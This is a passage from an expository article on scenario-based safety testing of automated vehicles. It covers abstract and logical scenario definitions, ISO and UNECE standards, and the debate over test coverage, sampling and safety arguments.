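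Steimle and colleagues left out the abstract scenario because work on it was still in progress. Neurohr and several co-authors had defined it in 2021 as a formal, declarative description that concentrates on complex and especially causal relations, and had placed it between the functional and the logical level. In a declarative description, the author states what must be true and software finds a way to make it true. A logical scenario is imperative, because it specifies who does what and within which ranges. One reason for the new level was city traffic, where road users can interact in so many ways that writing them all out is laborious.

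The idea of abstract scenarios was older than the term. Computer scientists had used logic to describe motorway traffic since 2011, at first to prove that lane changes were safe. In 2022 ASAM published OpenSCENARIO DSL, a second language under the OpenSCENARIO name, designed chiefly for abstract scenarios. It adopted the 2021 definition of the term.

ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, a chapter of that standard, shows the difference in code. In the logical example, a car drives for 24 seconds. It starts at 0 to 20 km/h, between 25 and 60 m along the road, and finishes at 40 to 80 km/h, between 150 and 350 m along. ASAM warns that such ranges can include impossible combinations. For instance, a car that accelerates evenly from a standstill to 40 km/h covers only 133 m in 24 seconds, so it cannot get from 25 m to 350 m. In the abstract example, an emergency vehicle cuts in from the right on any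 road with at least two lanes. The software may choose a police car, an ambulance or a fire engine, and any suitable place on the map.

ASAM also narrowed the functional level, which it defines as natural language that machines cannot read. A program could convert the functional scenarios from the Braunschweig ontology into simulator files, so they do not fit this definition well and were already partly abstract scenarios in ASAM's terms.

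Also in 2022, ISO published a vocabulary for test scenarios, ISO 34501, and a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, ISO 34502. ISO (2022) describes the definition of a scenario in ISO 34501 as an editorial reworking of the one in ISO 21448, with the same meaning. In its example, a pedestrian steps into the road, and the pedestrian's appearance becomes a "situation" from the point of view of the approaching car, much as in the 2015 paper. But the example also states that the car should slow down and stop until the pedestrian has crossed. Steimle and colleagues would put this expected behaviour in the test case, so the boundary between scenario and test case was still unsettled.

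### What the formal definitions show

In 2025, Neurohr and colleagues at DLR made the most thorough attempt to settle what the levels mean. They replaced the verbal definitions with mathematical ones, partly to resolve the ambiguity about how much a concrete scenario specifies.

They define a concrete scenario at the trajectory level, as a piecewise continuous function C: T → S that assigns a scene to every moment in a period T. An attribute-level concrete scenario becomes such a function once testers choose models of the road users. A logical scenario is a function from a parameter space X ⊂ ℝⁿ to these concrete scenarios, so each point in X gives one scenario. An abstract scenario is a formula in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually". It covers every course of events that satisfies both the formula and a model of how road users can behave.

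With these definitions they compared logical and abstract scenarios in four respects.

Abstract scenarios can express everything that logical ones can, and in theory more. If a road user can choose between two options at every instant of continuous time, there are more possible sequences of choices than real numbers, so no finite list of numerical parameters can distinguish them all. The proof does not apply to discrete time, which simulators use, and Neurohr and colleagues expect no practical difference. ASAM makes the stronger claim that no finite set of logical scenarios can replace an abstract one, because a map has endless locations and possible speeds. That argument is not convincing on its own, since a single parameter range in a logical scenario already contains infinitely many speeds.

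Logical scenarios take much more effort to specify than abstract ones. In one example, cars queue behind a slow tractor on a country road and overtake it while others come towards them. The abstract scenario specifies only that the cars start behind the tractor and end ahead of it. For n overtaking and m oncoming cars, this allows at least (n!)² · (m+n)!/(m! n!) different sequences of manoeuvres, which is 360 for three overtaking and two oncoming cars and more than 1.8 million for five and four. A logical scenario has to provide for all of these explicitly.

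Abstract scenarios take less work to write than logical ones but more work to turn into scenarios that can be run. Drawing thousands of parameter sets from a logical scenario usually takes seconds. For an abstract scenario, a solver has to find a course of events that meets all the constraints, and in some logics no procedure is guaranteed to find one. The comparison is a little unfair to abstract scenarios, because the solver produces complete movements, while a parameter set still has to go through the simulator.

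Monitoring means deciding whether a recorded drive belongs to a given scenario. For an abstract scenario, software checks whether the recording satisfies the scenario's formula. For a logical scenario, it has to work out which parameters and models could have produced the recording, which can be very hard. Neurohr and colleagues therefore rate logical scenarios as unsuitable for monitoring. Yet the Braunschweig group wanted to sort recordings into its generated types, and PEGASUS assigned its recordings to logical scenarios, though it needed separate metrics to do so. A rule such as "a car from the next lane enters the gap ahead" is in effect a small abstract scenario.

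The two levels therefore suit different jobs, and a developer who wants to generate tests and search recordings will probably need both. Bartocci and colleagues combined them in RoadLogic, which they describe as the first open-source tool to turn OpenSCENARIO DSL into simulations. A logic solver finds a rough plan that meets the constraints, a motion planner turns it into drivable paths, and a monitor checks the finished simulation against the original description. The process takes minutes, but all vehicles have to start from a standstill, which is awkward for motorway scenarios.

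### From test scenarios to approval

ISO 34505, published in June 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers how to turn scenarios into test cases for systems at Level 3 and above. A test case needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results. The standard also has criteria for judging scenarios, including their frequency, criticality and complexity, and for judging how well a set of tests covers the requirements and the operational domain. Hungar also needed frequency and criticality for the risk chart, but a common procedure for assessing them does not supply the missing data.

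These ISO standards do not determine whether a car may go on sale, which in much of the world depends on the regulations of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, such as the United States, do not. The text for countries that require approval, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

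According to the session reports on UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety management system, the safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is on the road. The safety management system consists of the manufacturer's processes for keeping the vehicle safe, and the safety case is the manufacturer's argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe. The texts do not provide an official catalogue of scenarios with pass marks.

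Scenario tests remain part of this approach. According to a summary of the parallel text, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test virtually, on tracks and on real roads. Assessors can then run confirmatory tests of their own. Under an explanation proposed in the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), they choose scenarios to suit the system, its ODD and the claims in the safety case, and may test inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to a published list of scenarios, but two assessors may test similar cars quite differently.

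The published summaries of both texts do not mention functional, logical or concrete scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, does not mention them either in its summary of the guidance document submitted on 13 November 2026, although it lists test environments and the structure of the safety case among the topics. Summaries are weak evidence about the wording of long legal texts. The Commission's proposal removed terms about deriving scenarios that the regulation itself did not use, which shows that the drafters were wary of imported vocabulary, but the summary does not identify those terms.

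Manufacturers can use the levels in their safety cases either way. A shared description matters more when organisations exchange test results or scenarios, as they did in PEGASUS. In September 2026 the UNECE working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on the exchange of scenario-relevant information, and its members will have to agree on what a scenario description contains.

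## The dispute over coverage, 2018 to 2026

In their 2018 proposal, Menzel and colleagues did not promise that their scenarios would cover everything a car might meet. They noted that Schuldt's techniques give no meaningful measure of coverage, and wrote that such a measure would have to take account of the test concept, the selection of scenarios and the test methods. Bergenhem and co-authors had held that developers can reach complete requirements only through a consistent, traceable and verifiable process, but Menzel and his colleagues wrote in a footnote that they thought a complete set impossible at higher levels of automation. If nobody has written a requirement down, nobody will test it, and a coverage figure calculated from the written requirements will not reveal the omission.

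Coverage involves three separate questions: whether the list contains every type of scenario, whether the tests sample each parameter space well enough, and whether a pass in simulation holds on the road. In 2020 Neurohr and colleagues, then at the OFFIS institute in Oldenburg, went through scenario-based testing step by step. They wanted the method to work, but they listed 16 conditions for which its users would need evidence.

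### Is the list complete?

Systematic methods help experts control the gap between the phenomena they list and the ones that matter, and an explicit model such as the Braunschweig ontology makes that gap visible. But Neurohr and colleagues see no way to guarantee that the list is complete. Experts also cannot work through all combinations in their heads, so the paper recommends supplementing their work with automated analysis.

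A list compiled from recordings leaves out anything that was not recorded. Someone also has to argue that the recording locations represent the whole ODD.

Even a complete list would not reduce the amount of testing, because sorting traffic into types leaves just as much traffic to test. Developers save effort only when they can justify leaving a type out. A list that was complete during development may also have gaps by the time the car is on sale, because new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, and human drivers may behave differently once automated cars are common.

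### Between the grid points

The main difficulty with the scenarios on the list is the number of possible tests. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, cite other researchers' counts of 10^31 test cases for a set of example scenarios, which a reduction method cut to 120 million, and 1.8 · 10^37 for an overtaking assistant. They advise caution because both counts depend on many assumptions.

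Even one small scenario takes a lot of work to test. In a Karlsruhe dissertation, *Methoden zur Ermittlung der Aussagekraft eines Logischen Szenarios*, Fuchs (2026) varies the speed of the automated car, the speed and starting point of a pedestrian, and the intensity of the rain. Twenty values for each of these four parameters give 160,000 combinations, though the dissertation incorrectly gives about 90,000. At one minute per run, simulating all 160,000 would take about 2,700 hours.

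Testers therefore run a selection of scenarios and assume that each result also holds for similar parameter values. Fuchs calls this the generalisation assumption. Neurohr and colleagues call it smoothness, meaning that a slight change in a parameter changes the outcome only slightly. The assumption seems reasonable for braking distances but much less so for perception, because image recognition based on machine learning can misclassify an object after a minor change in the input.

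In Hungar's cut-in, the gap ranges from 3 to 12 m, so ten evenly spaced tests cover every whole metre. An automated car that failed only at gaps between 7.1 and 7.9 m would pass all ten. A finer grid would find this failure, but with four parameters, halving the spacing of each takes about 16 times as many runs.

Random samples have no regular gaps, but they can miss a small region too. Suppose the car fails only when each of four parameters lies in a particular tenth of its range. The failures then occupy one ten-thousandth of the parameter space, and 3,000 samples drawn uniformly at random have a 26% chance of finding at least one.

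Testers can also sample values as often as they occur in real traffic. This assumes that common scenarios matter most for the safety argument, but a rare combination of values may be the dangerous one. The alternative is to search for critical scenarios with a metric such as the time to collision. The metric has to reflect real danger, and the search can find only dangers that the parameters describe and the simulator computes correctly. Critical values may form several separate regions, so a search that ends in one can miss the others. Neurohr and colleagues suggest repeating the search with other starting points and step sizes. This makes a miss less likely, but testers still cannot tell whether they have found every region.

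### What 3,000 passes are worth

Random tests of one logical scenario can nevertheless support a numerical claim. Suppose testers draw 3,000 concrete cut-ins at random and the car passes every test. If it fails in a proportion p of all cut-ins, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^3000

which is 5% when p is about 0.001. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the car fails in at most about 1 in 1,000 cut-ins. If it meets one cut-in per 100 km, that is at most one failure per 100,000 km.

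This bound holds only if the samples are independent and follow the distribution of cut-ins that the car will meet in its ODD. The simulator must also give the same result as the road, the pass criterion must catch every failure, the encounter rate must be right, and the software must not change afterwards. Passes from a grid, from boundary values or from a search for critical cases do not give this bound, because those samples are not random. Statisticians can correct for deliberate sampling bias, but only if they know how large it is.

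One failure per 100,000 km is also a modest result. German motorways average one fatal accident per 662 million km. To show that cut-ins alone cause no more than that, testers would need almost 20 million passed tests if every failure were fatal, or about 20,000 if one in a thousand were. Simulation could do this much faster than driving, since 1,000 computers could complete 20 million one-minute runs in two weeks.

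The bound does not cover scenarios that are not on the list. If an unlisted scenario occurs once every 100,000 km and the car always fails in it, it causes as many failures as the bound allows for all cut-ins together, and simulating more cut-ins would not reveal the scenario.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes microscopic risk, which a system poses in a single scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk it poses to society. The team came from TU Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, which funded the work. They looked for ways to measure macroscopic risk with less driving, but every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace field tests.

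### From the simulator to the road

A simulation model captures only the properties that seemed relevant for its purpose, so Steimle and colleagues ask whether its results are "sufficiently valid" for that purpose, rather than whether the simulator is valid in general. For example, a simple vehicle model that merges the two wheels of each axle into one may be enough for following a truck, while swerving on a wet curve may require a model with all four wheels.

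For this reason they match each test case to a test bench configuration, which is the set of real and simulated elements in a test bench and their parameter values. General labels such as "software in the loop" are too coarse, because two test benches of that kind can contain different vehicle models. The method derives the functions that a test bench must provide from an automated vehicle's architecture and its interactions with its surroundings. Testers classify the available configurations by these functions and choose the most suitable one for each test case. Some inputs still require expert judgement.

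The method does not settle how to prove that a configuration is valid. Steimle and colleagues report that experts commonly compare graphs from simulations with graphs from test drives by eye, which is subjective and hardly feasible for a large catalogue of tests. Neurohr and colleagues add that both the models and the interactions between them need validation. The comparison also needs measurements from real driving, which will be scarcest for the rare and dangerous scenarios that testers most want to simulate.

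### The case for a finite set

The most ambitious reply came from VVM (Verification and Validation Methods), a publicly funded successor to PEGASUS that dealt with city traffic. Galbas, Nolte and colleagues argue in the *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (June 2024) that developers can reduce the infinite parameter space to a large but finite set of logical scenarios that represents the ODD. The dispute is within one research community, as the paper's ten editors include Hungar; Lukas Westhofen, who co-wrote the list of conditions in 2020; and Marcus Nolte and Nayel Fabian Salem from Maurer's institute.

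The project calls these scenarios core scenarios. The set has to be as small as possible and still represent the uses of the system, its hazards and the ODD. Galbas and colleagues give three reasons to believe that such a set can be complete enough: they have a method for describing the elements of the ODD, a formal proof that they can generate a sufficiently complete model from it, and a way to check the model against real traffic. For this check, developers sort observations from the target area into the core scenarios, and any observation that does not fit reveals a gap.

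This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can think of everything, because developers no longer rely only on their imagination. The proof alone could not answer that objection, because it applies to a model and cannot establish that the model matches what happens on the road.

The farther the test vehicles have driven, the more the check can show. If 300,000 km of representative driving contain nothing outside the core scenarios, then with 95% confidence the car will meet an unlisted scenario at most once per 100,000 km on average. This assumes that such encounters are independent and occur at a constant rate. The calculation for cut-ins lacked an upper limit of this kind. But the check cannot show that no unlisted scenarios exist. Showing that the car meets one at most once per 662 million km would take about 2 billion km of driving, and scenario-based testing was supposed to make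 such distances unnecessary.

The result also depends on how broad the core scenarios are. A pedestrian carrying a large mirror across the road still fits "a pedestrian crosses the road", although the mirror may confuse the car's sensors. If the core scenarios are broad, developers will rarely find a new one. Narrower scenarios would reveal more gaps but require more tests.

Galbas and colleagues write that their approach can convincingly prove that an automated driving system is safe, but this is hard to reconcile with the open problems they list. Even with a manageable number of safety-critical factors, testing every combination would exceed any realistic budget, and combinations that are each improbable still matter collectively. Developers also still need methods for combining the risks of many scenarios into an estimate for the whole ODD. VVM had a serious argument that its list of factors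 was complete, but it had not solved the sampling problem.

### What the newer measures count

Other researchers have tried to measure coverage directly. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026), which cites the 2018 paper on the open coverage problem, represents each traffic scene as a graph. The nodes are road users, and the edges are relations such as following, driving alongside or approaching from the opposite direction. A program searches each graph for 18 typical patterns.

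One study compared 17,000 scenes from a dataset recorded in six American cities with 2,050 scenes generated in the simulator CARLA. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes. One pattern, a cut-out at an intersection, in which a vehicle ahead leaves the lane, occurred in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following occurred in 31.8% of the recorded scenes and 42.3% of the simulated ones. Testers can use these differences to decide which scenes to add. But the method only compares the simulated scenes with the recorded ones, so testers cannot use it to find what is missing from both.

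Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, reduced the computation needed to sort recordings. They used 90,000 scenes from the test fleet of the American company Nuro and 68 types of conflict from a study of human drivers. A largely automated program labelled 10,000 scenes. The team trained a vision-language model on these labels and used it to label the other 80,000. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the vision-language model's labels from data that the car's perception system had already computed.

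The small model achieved an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.84 for the large one, where 1 would mean no wrong or missing labels. The small model took about 7 seconds per scene instead of 69. A company could use it to count how often its fleet has met each known type of conflict, but the count would omit any conflict outside the 68 types because the model has no label for it.

A high coverage figure can also reward useless tests. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, studied simulators in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car under test. They examined 1,219 collisions and hard-braking events from one such simulator and classified 690 as artefacts. An emergency stop at a break in the digital map, for example, says nothing about the car. They then compared several ways of choosing 100 of these events:

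| Selection by | Coverage score | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| coverage alone | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
| risk alone | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

WM-Cov scores events higher for risk, realism and new coverage, and lower for repetition and artefacts. Its success is partly built in, because it penalises the kind of event that the team had already classified as invalid. That classification was also less reliable than the table suggests. In an audit of 141 events, the labels agreed in only 41% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over duplicates, and the artefact labels matched perfectly. Even so, more than half of the events chosen for coverage alone provided no evidence about the car.

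### A safety argument around the tests

Maurer's institute has recently concentrated on how manufacturers can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Maurer is the last author of three papers on the subject from 2025 and 2026. Neither Menzel nor Bagschik is a co-author, so Maurer is the only author these papers share with the 2018 proposal.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) begin *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* by distinguishing the everyday sense of "safe", which can mean free of all danger, from the engineers' sense, which means that the remaining risk is tolerable. Nolte and colleagues argue that automated vehicles can be safe only in the engineers' sense, because developers cannot foresee every scenario and an extremely cautious car would be of little use as transport. On this view, a vehicle can be safe despite incomplete coverage, but somebody has to justify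 the remaining risk.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) applies this to testing. Gaps in knowledge lead to incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete tests. The 2018 footnote has become a starting point. Manufacturers can therefore no longer just collect test reports and other documents; they need an argument that connects this evidence to the claim of acceptable risk.

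The paper derives ten requirements for such an argument, partly from the literature and partly from the needs of people who write or assess it. The argument has one part on the vehicle, one on the development process, and others on laws, standards and the context of use. In a "soundness argument", the developers explain how they dealt with uncertainty in their own reasoning. The group adapted much of the structure from VVM in a project on automated trucks.

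Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, want developers to write the safety argument alongside the system from the start. They reject the expectation that more testing after development can establish safety. Developers who write the argument last tend to build it around whatever evidence they already have. They link this bias to severe incidents in aviation and cite the inquiry into the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230.

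Their example is an automated truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The argument includes the claim that the truck detects when it has left its ODD and then enters a minimal-risk state. After release, the manufacturer monitors how often the truck fails to detect heavy snow. If this happens too often, the manufacturer may have to correct the original assumptions, restrict the ODD further or change the sensors, and then revise the argument.

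Scenario tests would serve as evidence for individual claims in such an argument. For instance, the 3,000 passed cut-ins would support the claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 such scenarios. Claims about the simulator's validity and the distribution of the samples would need their own evidence. Monitoring could reveal that cut-ins are more frequent than the developers assumed. The approach does not improve the tests themselves, and a well-structured argument can still be wrong. The 2026 paper demonstrates the approach only on this minimal example, and the group is still working on a complete argument for a specific ODD.
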